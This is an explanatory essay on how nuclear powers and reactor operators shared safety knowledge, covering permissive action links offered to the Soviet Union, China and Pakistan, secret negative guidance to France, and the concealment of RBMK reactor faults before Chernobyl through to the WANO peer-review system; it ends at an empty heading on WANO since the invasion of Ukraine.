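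Longer codes are harder to guess, but a thief may try to wire around the lock instead. The first PALs were vulnerable to this, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, began work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone tampered with it, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach would work. Entering too many wrong codes into a later PAL, or trying to bypass it, disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

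These improvements also made the locks harder to discuss with foreigners. An early PAL is essentially a coded switch in an electrical circuit, but a later one depends on the weapon around it. To explain it fully, an American engineer would have to say which circuits it interrupts, what the protective barrier detects and how the weapon disables itself. Some of that information could help a rival design its own warheads or disable American ones, because a rival that knew what triggered the self-disabling mechanism could try to set it off.

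Outsiders can't tell exactly how sensitive these details are, because most remain secret. The United States has offered information about PAL designs to other nuclear powers, which suggests officials worry most about thieves and countries without nuclear weapons.

### McNaughton's speech and the Soviet locks

On December 19, 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Department official John McNaughton described the American PAL system in general terms at an arms-control symposium at the University of Michigan. Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted Soviet leaders to know about it. The Soviet Union had not put its missile forces on full alert during the crisis, and administration officials thought one reason was that Soviet leaders didn't trust their own controls. In 1963 American scientists reportedly explained the system to Soviet scientists at a Pugwash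 conference on disarmament in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia.

A public speech had advantages over a private offer. It required no negotiation, and it disclosed only what Washington was willing to let everyone know. It was also fairly easy to believe, because the United States was paying to put the same locks on its own weapons.

The main argument against telling the Soviets was that safer weapons might encourage them to keep more of their forces on alert. If distrust of their own controls had held them back in October 1962, better locks would remove that restraint. The American military's behavior made this plausible. It had long resisted permissive action links, and it accepted them partly because it could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. If a lock halves the risk of unauthorized use for each missile on alert, but the rival responds by putting three times as many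 missiles on alert, the total risk rises by half.

Both the hope and the fear were based on the assumption that Soviet control was weak. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a system that was highly centralized from the start, though it didn't use locks. A special branch of the Defense Ministry kept the warheads in storage, and the early ballistic missiles were on duty without warheads. An order to use the weapons had to include codes that matched ones the General Staff had already distributed. Most Soviet commanders in 1962 could not have launched a nuclear weapon on their own, because they didn't have one. The navy was an exception, because crews took custody of nuclear weapons when their ships deployed with them.

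In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos with their warheads attached. This matched the prediction made in the argument about alerts, but Podvig attributes the change to missiles that could stay ready for longer, and American advice about locks may have had nothing to do with it.

The evidence on whether the Soviets adopted PALs is mixed. Marshal V. F. Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, acknowledged in the mid-1980s that modern Soviet missiles had automatic functions like those of a PAL and that his country had received the early American information. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist with 30 years' experience of nuclear systems, as saying that battlefield weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than the larger strategic ones. Both statements imply the Soviets had locks of some sort by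 then. But Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in 2004 that they never had PALs and relied on people watching other people.

Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a PAL. The command system that Soviet engineers began to design in the late 1960s blocks a launch without necessarily putting a lock inside the warhead. In peacetime, the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order until national leaders send a preliminary command. The designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig adds that devices similar to PALs arrived "much later" than the first weapons. Given that delay, McNaughton's speech probably gave Soviet engineers no more than an idea they could have had themselves.

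Americans were willing to say more. In 1965 a government committee under Roswell Gilpatric recommended that Washington consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices for their weapons. Sidney Graybeal, who helped negotiate with the Soviets around 1970, later said that the Americans had been ready to provide information about PALs but that the Soviets had shown no interest.

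### The accident agreement of 1971

Those negotiations produced the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the two governments signed on September 30, 1971. Each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, as it saw fit. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon would try to make it harmless or destroy it.

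Two other duties concerned false alarms. Each side would report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. Each would also announce in advance any planned missile launch that would extend beyond its own territory toward the other side. They would use the Moscow–Washington hotline for urgent messages.

Each side gave up little under the agreement because it required so little explanation. A government had to report an emergency but not its cause, and didn't have to report an accident at home that the other side was unlikely to misread. In 1961, for example, an American bomber had crashed in North Carolina with two nuclear bombs, and the crash set off all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of them. Soviet engineers might have learned a lot from an account of that crash, but the 1971 terms probably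 wouldn't have required the United States to give one.

Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil had confirmed an attack, and they had built backup command posts so that they could wait. Knowing this might have calmed the Americans, but Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain these principles to Washington and doubts that an explanation would have succeeded. Americans were skeptical when the Soviet Union declared in 1982 that it would not use nuclear weapons first.

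### Negative guidance to France

France was an American ally, but it had built its bomb against American wishes. Successive administrations refused to help, partly because they feared West Germany would want a bomb too. President Nixon reversed this policy after meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought a more effective French nuclear force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union.

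France received help with nuclear safety early because few people in Washington objected to it. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, which draws on declassified papers, contrasts this help with the more controversial proposal to improve French missiles. Kissinger saw safety advice mainly as an easy way to please an ally. He told Nixon that the first steps would be a "political gesture to Paris" without a major change in policy toward other countries. In 1971 Nixon settled on what officials called minimal aid, which included advice on nuclear safety, computer exports and help to make existing missiles more reliable.

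The French wanted more, and in secret talks in the summer of 1973 Defense Minister Robert Galley asked for "negative guidance" on the trigger of the French warhead. This meant that the Americans would tell the French whether their own design was on the right track, without giving them a design. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes Kissinger explaining that Americans could "critique what you are doing. We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'" Negative guidance was a way around the Atomic Energy Act's ban on transferring weapon designs.

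Burr compares the method to the game of twenty questions. Suppose a laboratory has eight candidate designs and knows that exactly one will work. If it tests them one at a time, it may need seven explosions. An expert who already knows the answer can identify the right design with three yes-or-no replies, each of which eliminates half of the remaining designs. The replies contain very little information, but they save the recipient a lot of testing because the expert's country has already done the experiments. The recipient also has to reveal its plans when it asks.

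It isn't clear when the Americans began giving negative guidance. Kissinger wanted to release information slowly, in "tid-bits," to make the French "drool" and to keep France from uniting with its neighbors against American interests. In 1975 his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told French officials that the law was an obstacle and that the White House had promised only to look at the problem. Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, revealed the program in 1989 after interviewing more than 100 former officials. He believed the Americans did provide the guidance and that cooperation was probably most intense under President Carter.

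Ullman's sources also admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told French colleagues over meals once they had permission to talk. Such spillover is hard to limit because officials can choose which documents to send, but experts can reveal a good deal in conversation just by asking a question or frowning.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the George H. W. Bush administration confirmed the cooperation but denied that it was illegal, and added that a 1985 amendment to an older agreement with France had allowed the two countries to exchange classified information on safety, security and reliability. Ullman thought the program had almost certainly broken the law, but he conceded that most of the exchanges had avoided weapon design.

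### Jeffrey Ding's explanation

The Soviet Union learned about PALs in the 1960s, but China couldn't get them in the 1990s. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attributes this difference largely to the technology. The study found that complex safety techniques require close cooperation and trust.

Jeffrey Ding argues that prior technical cooperation matters much more for sharing complex techniques than simple ones, because complex techniques depend on tacit knowledge. A government can pass on a simple technique, even to an enemy, by describing it. Sharing a complex one requires engineers to work together near each other's secrets. Governments will accept that danger only if their experts have already worked together, learned what they can safely discuss and come to trust one another.

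He tests the argument on four cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power, and draws on 20 interviews. The cases vary in how complex the technique was and how much the two sides had already worked together.

| Case | What was at issue | Earlier technical cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The idea of a simple lock | Very little | Americans described it |
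| China, 1990–1999 | Modern PALs | Recent and limited | China did not get them |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and container monitoring | Substantial, from 1988 | Joint projects |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Modern PALs, and simpler security equipment | Very little | Only the simpler help |

### Russia after the Joint Verification Experiment

The Russian case is the one in which rivals worked together on complex techniques, and it began with a dispute over how to measure nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty's entry into force was delayed because the Americans doubted they could verify it. They wanted to measure each explosion with a cable in a nearby hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure earth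 tremors from a distance.

The two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists brought instruments to Nevada in August to help measure an American explosion, and American scientists did the same for a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. An instrument close to a bomb may pick up clues to its design, so the two sides had to agree on how to measure the explosion's size without learning anything else. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for verification.

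The scientists had practice working near each other's secrets before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another, and in December 1994 the governments signed an agreement setting up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which lasted until 2007. One of its projects, TOBOS, developed a way to monitor containers for nuclear weapons and materials. The problem resembled the one in 1988, because the monitor had to detect tampering without revealing the design of the weapon inside.

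This exchange was part of a much larger US effort to help Russia secure its weapons, its poorly guarded nuclear material and its underemployed weapons scientists. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, credit that effort with an important part in reducing the danger. Siegfried Hecker was director of Los Alamos when the effort began, so he is judging a program he helped create.

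### China and the Cox report

Contacts with China had begun earlier but developed more slowly. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces the first link between the two weapons programs to a Washington banquet in January 1979. Agnew, by then the director of Los Alamos, met a Chinese physicist he knew only as K. C. Wang and told him that his interest was "defense science." Agnew didn't know that this was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

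The meeting led to an invitation, and Agnew visited China in 1980, after he had left Los Alamos. He agreed to return only if he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts arranged it, and he became the first Westerner to go there. He walked through the tunnels and, with his hosts' permission, took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze. His former colleagues wanted to know how well the ground carried the shock of an explosion, which would help them estimate the size of Chinese tests.

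In 1995 the leaders of the American and Chinese weapons laboratories set up a formal exchange, partly because the one with Russia had gone well. It began with workshops in the United States, and the first substantial joint project demonstrated ways to guard and keep track of nuclear material at a civilian site in China. Chinese experts also asked about permissive action links (PALs) in the 1990s, but Washington never supplied them.

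In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American weapon secrets and of using the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence. Independent experts at Stanford disputed the committee's findings. China's weapons laboratories then ended the exchange by suspending direct contact with the American ones, as Brandt and Hecker recount.

After four years of workshops and one demonstration at a civilian plant, the Americans and Chinese had much less experience with each other than the Americans and Russians had, which fits Jeffrey Ding's argument. But by 1999 American politicians were so suspicious of China that they might have blocked a transfer of PALs no matter how well the scientists knew one another.

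### Pakistan and the kill switch

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that terrorists or sympathetic insiders might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. Over the next six years the Bush administration spent almost $100 million on a secret program to help Pakistan protect its arsenal, as David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007. The money paid for such things as helicopters, night-vision goggles, fencing, detectors and training. Washington considered sharing PALs as well but decided against it.

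Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. This was a reasonable fear, since a PAL's purpose is to stop a weapon from working, and a buyer who didn't design it can't easily be sure who else has a code. Pakistan said it had developed its own locks.

Trust therefore mattered to the recipient as well as to the donor. This may also explain, apart from any concern about American secrets, why early PALs were easy to share. The Soviet Union received an idea and its engineers could build the lock themselves, so the United States had no way to hide a kill switch in it.

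### Law, politics and the Soviet collapse

American officials had legal reasons to treat these countries differently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the recognized nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons or gain control over them. It recognizes only countries that tested before 1967, so China counts as a nuclear power and Pakistan does not. A cautious official might refuse to share locks with Pakistan on legal grounds alone, although lawyers could argue that a lock helps nobody acquire a weapon.

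That doesn't explain the refusal to China. The Atomic Energy Act was a more general obstacle, but officials found ways to work within or around it when they wanted to. McNaughton gave a general description, and Nixon's aides tried to use negative guidance. So although the law limited what officials could share, it can't fully explain their choices.

Improved political relations are a more serious alternative to Jeffrey Ding's explanation. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev were already improving relations when they approved the 1988 experiment. Perhaps the same goodwill led to both the experiment and the later exchange, and the scientists' acquaintance added little. The experiment itself counts somewhat against this view, because it gave both sides practice in protecting secrets during joint work, a skill they would not have gained from goodwill alone.

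The effect of the Soviet collapse is harder to separate from that of earlier cooperation. The collapse left Russian laboratories in need of money. It also greatly increased the chance that someone would steal a Russian weapon, and it made Russia a weaker competitor. By the rule in the first section, each of these last two changes would make the United States more willing to share, even with scientists it had never met. The collapse can't explain the 1988 experiment, which came three years earlier, but the exchange on warheads started only afterward, so we can't know whether it would have happened if the Soviet Union had survived.

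Four cases are too few to settle this. Russia differed from China in its earlier cooperation with American scientists, its political relations with Washington and how dangerous its weapons had become, and any of these could explain the different results. Complexity is also an imperfect measure of how much a device would reveal. American weapons contain a safety mechanism that responds only to an elaborate electrical signal that is unlikely to occur by accident. Designing the signal took very detailed analysis, yet the government usually treats it as unclassified because it protects against accidents rather than enemies.

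Britain had a closer technical relationship with the United States than any other country, and American officials apparently demonstrated PALs to the British, but Britain decided not to adopt them. Cooperation can make a transfer possible without giving the recipient a reason to want the device. France had much less experience of joint weapons work with the United States, yet the White House considered helping with French warheads because it expected to gain strategically. Jeffrey Ding's argument is more convincing about how countries share complex techniques than about whether they will decide to share them.

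### American and Chinese contacts since 1999

American and Chinese experts kept working together after the Cox report, but on civilian matters. In 2005 they jointly demonstrated technology for managing nuclear material, and in 2008 they cooperated to protect the Beijing Olympics from radiological attack. They opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing in 2016.

Stanford researchers also ran an unofficial program with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 until the pandemic halted the meetings in early 2020. The experts included members of a strategic studies center at the academy that designs China's weapons. To avoid passing on technology, the program concentrated on how to define threats and decide what a security system should do. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could by then build whatever security equipment it thought essential, so joint work on requirements was more useful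 than help with devices. Participants worked through scenarios such as a terrorist attack with a "dirty bomb," which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and later turned to North Korea's nuclear program.

This approach kept spillover low but also kept the experts away from the locks and warheads that Chinese scientists had asked about in the 1990s. Its benefits are hard to measure. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* finds that nuclear security improved in the United States, Russia and China over about two decades, and attributes this to both cooperation and each country's own work.

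Hecker gives cooperation more credit, arguing that it helped China develop modern nuclear regulation, improve the security of its nuclear material and become a more responsible nuclear power. He also rejects the common American belief that China's weapons program succeeded mainly by stealing American secrets, which he says underestimates China's ability to innovate. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, after Soviet help had ended and before scientific exchange with the United States resumed. This supports his view of the early program, though it can't show what China later gained from espionage or exchanges. China's nuclear forces are now approaching those of the United States and Russia, so American officials have more reason than in 1995 to worry about both spillover and a Chinese accident.

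Strategic competition has derailed official U.S.-Chinese cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. On July 28 and 29, 2026, NTI and two Chinese organizations brought American and Chinese experts to the training center near Beijing for the latest in a series of unofficial meetings that began in 2018. Thorpe also describes the official channels as down but thinks the experts still agree on a good deal.

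## Reactor accidents: from Soviet concealment to a worldwide exchange of reports

Reports on power reactor accidents are easier to share than locks for nuclear warheads, because they contain no equipment that could hide a kill switch and seldom help a rival build anything. Soviet officials nevertheless kept these reports from other countries, and sometimes from the crews of their own reactors.

On September 29, 1957, less than two weeks before the fire at Windscale, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym. The tank's cooling system had failed without anyone noticing, as Thomas Rabl recounts on the Environment and Society Portal. The waste heated to about 350°C and exploded, bursting a 160-ton concrete lid. Fallout settled over 20,000 square kilometers, where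 270,000 people lived. Officials evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages but gave no public explanation. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

### What the CIA knew about Kyshtym

Most people in the West first heard of the accident from *Two decades of dissidence*, an article about Soviet scientists by the émigré Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev (1976). A year later, American campaigners obtained CIA papers about it and accused the agency of hiding what it knew for nearly 20 years, as NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported.

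Rabl believes that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960, from informants and aerial photographs, and kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium site. An internal CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), supports only part of this. Written 21 years after the explosion by an official advising the CIA's director, the memo calls the agency's released reports low in quality and mostly exaggerated. It also refers to a reactor accident and describes an explosion in a waste store, the actual cause, as "a scientifically incredible event."

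The memo fits Rabl's account of the motive better. The official advised against publishing anything, partly because Americans were debating reactor safety and waste storage and the CIA could be drawn into the debate. But that advice dates from 1978, and in 1960 protecting informants and spy flights would have been reason enough to say nothing.

American scientists couldn't agree on the cause either. *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, a report from Los Alamos, rejected a waste accident and blamed general Soviet carelessness. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach came closer in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980). They suspected obsolete methods of storing waste, but said that only the Soviet Union could settle the matter and that its experience of the clean-up would be invaluable to other countries. A commissioner of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, had also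 asked for information about the accident in May 1978. The CIA could have told these people sooner that something had gone badly wrong in the Urals, but only the Soviet government could have warned them to watch the cooling of their waste tanks, of which Hanford had many.

### Two faults in the RBMK reactor

The secrecy did more damage inside the Soviet Union, where it kept reactor crews from learning about the RBMK, a large Soviet power reactor. Graphite slowed the reactor's neutrons, and ordinary water flowing through about 1,700 separate channels carried away heat. The first RBMK started up near Leningrad in 1973, and Chernobyl, in Ukraine, later had four.

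One fault of the RBMK was that more steam could speed up the reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. It arose because steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons, while the graphite kept slowing neutrons whether or not the water boiled.

Physicists measure such effects in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay after a nucleus splits. Below 1 β, these delayed neutrons keep changes in power slow enough to control, but above it power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would add about 2 β and then shut the reaction down, but later calculations gave about 5 β and no shutdown. These figures come from a Soviet commission that reinvestigated Chernobyl under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer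 of the plant. Its findings appear as an annex to *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The other fault was in the control rods. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it, which kept water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out before the absorber arrived. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, lowering the rod at first sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully.

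How much this mattered depended on the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods still in the core. With a margin of 30 rods, pressing the emergency button slowed the reaction strongly from the start, but with 7 it could speed the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

In the early hours of November 30, 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear plant were taking a turbine out of service when one of them disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. After a shutdown, xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up and makes a reactor hard to restart. To overcome it, the crew broke the operating rules and pulled out nearly all the control rods. The reaction revived only in a small region around one channel. That region took too much of the load, so the fuel there overheated and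 the channel burst. Workers later removed nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactive release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the night of the accident mostly from memoirs, and the witnesses disagree. Abakumov, an engineer on the shift, blames the senior operator, Mikhail Karrask, for raising the power too fast, while Karrask thought the crew deserved medals for preventing something worse. But Abakumov and other witnesses agree that the plant put its electricity quota ahead of its rules, and that the crew feared for their bonuses.

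The Leningrad plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons program. That ministry investigated the accident itself and wouldn't show the results to the Ministry of Power, which was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident and asked to see the log, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with the other ministry. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one channel.

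Some of the lesson did lead to changes in the reactor and its rules. Yusov and colleagues report that designers added control rods and automatic local controls and set a minimum margin of 15 rods. But Chernobyl's operators received the number without the reason for it. The IAEA advisers found that the operators thought they needed the margin to keep power even across the core, and didn't know that a low margin made the reactor unstable and could make the emergency rods dangerous. Operators who believe a limit is for smooth running rather than safety will be more willing to break it when conditions are difficult.

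The second warning came in November and December 1983, when physicists starting up new RBMKs measured the control-rod fault directly at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that exploded 28 months later. This time the chief designer wrote to every plant with an RBMK, announcing design changes and a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never made the changes, and the plants never added the limit to their instructions. According to the advisers, many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, and then "apparently the matter was forgotten."

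The designer's proposed limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods, out of 211, might not have been enough. Steinberg's commission calculated that it would still have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5. Other proposals from 1983, such as redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath them, would have dealt with the fault itself.

Chernobyl's management had been told about the 1983 finding, and physicists had measured the effect at the plant itself. Nobody has shown that the operators on duty in 1986 read the designer's letter, and the commission concluded that the designers never made the danger clear to operating staff. Secrecy explains why Chernobyl didn't learn from Leningrad, but not why nobody acted on the Ignalina finding.

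### What the Soviet Union told Vienna

On April 26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 was testing whether a turbine coasting to a stop could power the cooling pumps. After an unplanned drop in power, they held the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, far below the planned 700 to 1,000, with a reactivity margin equivalent to 6 to 8 control rods. At 1:23:40 a.m. they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

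In August 1986, Soviet scientists presented their account to foreign experts in Vienna. The USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986) gave the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this explanation plausible and based their first report on it. Six years later, in INSAG-7, they re-examined the accusations against the staff.

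| Accusation in Vienna | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it didn't affect the accident |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown triggered by the loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power, and a shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
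| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade it, though the flow in some pumps was too high |
| They let the margin fall too low | True, and more dangerous than the first account had explained |

The Soviet delegation had admitted that the reactor had a positive void coefficient, but it left out the control-rod fault, the earlier warnings about it and the ways the design broke the Soviet Union's own safety rules. A careful reader could have found a hint of the fault in the list of remedies, which included keeping every rod at least 1.2 meters inside the core so that the reaction at the bottom wouldn't grow as the rods came down. Some foreign analysts found the fault when they tried to reproduce the surge from the Soviet data. Steam alone didn't produce enough power, so they looked for another mechanism and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

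The advisers still thought the operators had behaved badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor wasn't in the planned condition. They left open what had started the surge, but called the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor." Steinberg, who is more certain, told Nuclear Engineering International that the crew pressed the button because the test was over, with no alarm sounding, and that the surge began only afterward. He had worked at Chernobyl and had reason to defend its staff, but he says a separate report signed by the reactor's designers, also annexed to INSAG-7, reaches much the same conclusions.

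By Steinberg's account, the Soviet leadership knew in 1986 that what it told foreigners about the accident was wrong. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, considered 13 explanations in May and June and accepted only the one involving the rods. The same institute then prepared the Vienna report. The Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, had also concluded that the designers had made serious mistakes. Steinberg can only guess at the government's motive, but he suspects that the weapons ministry persuaded it to protect the industry's reputation.

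The obstacle to sharing was political, because the truth would have embarrassed powerful institutions and might have led other countries to demand that the reactors close. Under the first section's rule for sharing, spillover can't have been the obstacle, since no Western company wanted to build an RBMK and a description of its faulty rods would have given nobody an advantage. Soviet engineers still began modifying the remaining RBMKs within weeks, but the false account spared foreign operators the uncomfortable question of whether their own designers had told them everything. Western industry spokesmen, who were trying to reassure the public, readily repeated the story about reckless operators.

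### The early-notification convention

Monitors in Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow announced any accident. In May 1986 the leaders of seven industrialized countries issued a statement asking the Soviet Union to explain the cause and calling for broader IAEA guidelines on sharing information (included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2019). That September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later.

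A country that joins the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident must promptly notify other countries, directly or through the IAEA, when an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, the place and what it knows of the cause, and then send updates. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

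The convention would have required a prompt warning about Chernobyl, but probably not about Kyshtym, where the fallout landed on Soviet territory. No government would have had to report the Ignalina test, because it released no radioactive material. Like the 1971 Soviet-American agreement on nuclear weapons accidents, the convention provides for warning other countries of danger. Operators needed a separate arrangement to share lessons from failures that hurt nobody.

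### INPO and WANO

American operators had already built a system for exchanging reports. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the crew misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no warning went out in time. Nobody had the job of making sure that plants learned of each other's close calls, although no law or secret ministry prevented it.

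Later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do that job and to evaluate one another's plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on May 15, 1989, and WANO modeled many of its programs on INPO.

When something goes wrong at a plant, even a failed component, the operator reports it to a WANO database that every member can read. Specialists from WANO's regional centers look for patterns and write up the important ones. They also keep a collection of "just-in-time" reports, described in the IAEA's *Operators*, so that a crew can check what has gone wrong elsewhere just before starting a job.

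The other way is peer review, which began in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary, according to WANO. A team of 15 to 20 people from other operators spends two or three weeks at a station, compares its work with the industry's best practice and leaves a list of recommendations. WANO later checks whether the station has a workable plan to carry them out. The reviewers don't judge whether the station complies with national regulations, and WANO has no power to punish anyone.

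Both activities are confidential. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, explained in a late 2022 interview, World Nuclear News' *In Quotes*, that plants should be able to discuss their weaknesses without reading about them in the national press or having a regulator intervene.

Engkvist acknowledged that operators compete in electricity markets, but said a serious accident anywhere would hurt all of them, making them "hostages of each other, more or less." Before 2011, he helped manage a group of German and Swedish reactors whose owners were about to sign contracts to extend the lives of the German ones. The plan collapsed overnight after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

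This is a very strong form of shared harm, because an accident on another continent could put an operator out of business. Operators also risked little by sharing information. A Spanish utility doesn't compete with a Korean one for customers, and advice on maintaining a pump won't help either of them dominate the industry. Reactor operators had far more to gain from openness, and less to lose, than companies or governments racing to build a new technology first.

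### Does the exchange make reactors safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO's founding. The average reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year in the early 1980s and less than once a year by the 2000s. Regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody has measured how much.

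The worldwide record of severe accidents is too short to settle the question. Power reactors had accumulated roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation when WANO began and have added roughly 15,000 since. Of the three best-known accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl fall in the first period and Fukushima in the second. Even if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, there would be about a 16% chance that at least two of the three fell in the first period. The comparison is also biased against the years before WANO, because operators founded it in response to Chernobyl.

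Individual cases are better evidence that sharing can help, since a warning from Davis-Besse or Leningrad would have described almost exactly what later went wrong at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. They also show how easily people ignore warnings. The lessons of Three Mile Island, including better operator training and systematic study of operating experience, were public, but the IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

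Peer review is meant to deal with this by sending people to check. But Engkvist said that WANO's reviews, held every four years with a follow-up after two, were too infrequent to show whether a station's plans were working, and that WANO was moving to roughly quarterly feedback.

### Confidentiality and Fukushima

Critics object that confidentiality protects bad operators. If a review finds that a plant is dangerous, the people who live nearby don't learn of it, and managers who have ignored earlier reviews can keep doing so. Something like this happened at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticized privately for years before American regulators shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

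The usual defense of confidentiality is that without it there would be fewer frank reports to publish. This is a good argument for protecting reports of mistakes, especially when the staff who write them could be punished, but a weaker one for protecting a plant that has failed to fix a known problem through several reviews, because by then everyone inside the system already knows about it. INPO works partly because a strong regulator backs it and because the utilities' insurer considers its evaluations when setting premiums. WANO has members in countries with weak regulators, and it can hardly expel a poor performer without losing its only access to the plant.

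In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, cut off its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, belonged to WANO. In 2008 the company's own engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 meters could reach the site, but managers put off a response. Operators also had a precedent in France, where a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in 1999 and disabled some of its safety equipment. As with Ignalina, the information existed, but the people in charge did not act on it. WANO's reviewers were also unlikely to notice the flood risk, because they concentrated on how well crews ran a plant and not on whether it could withstand a large wave.

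WANO responded with a commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries. It widened the reviews to cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of design, and it shortened the interval between them, which had been as long as six years. The reviews remained confidential.

### WANO since the invasion of Ukraine

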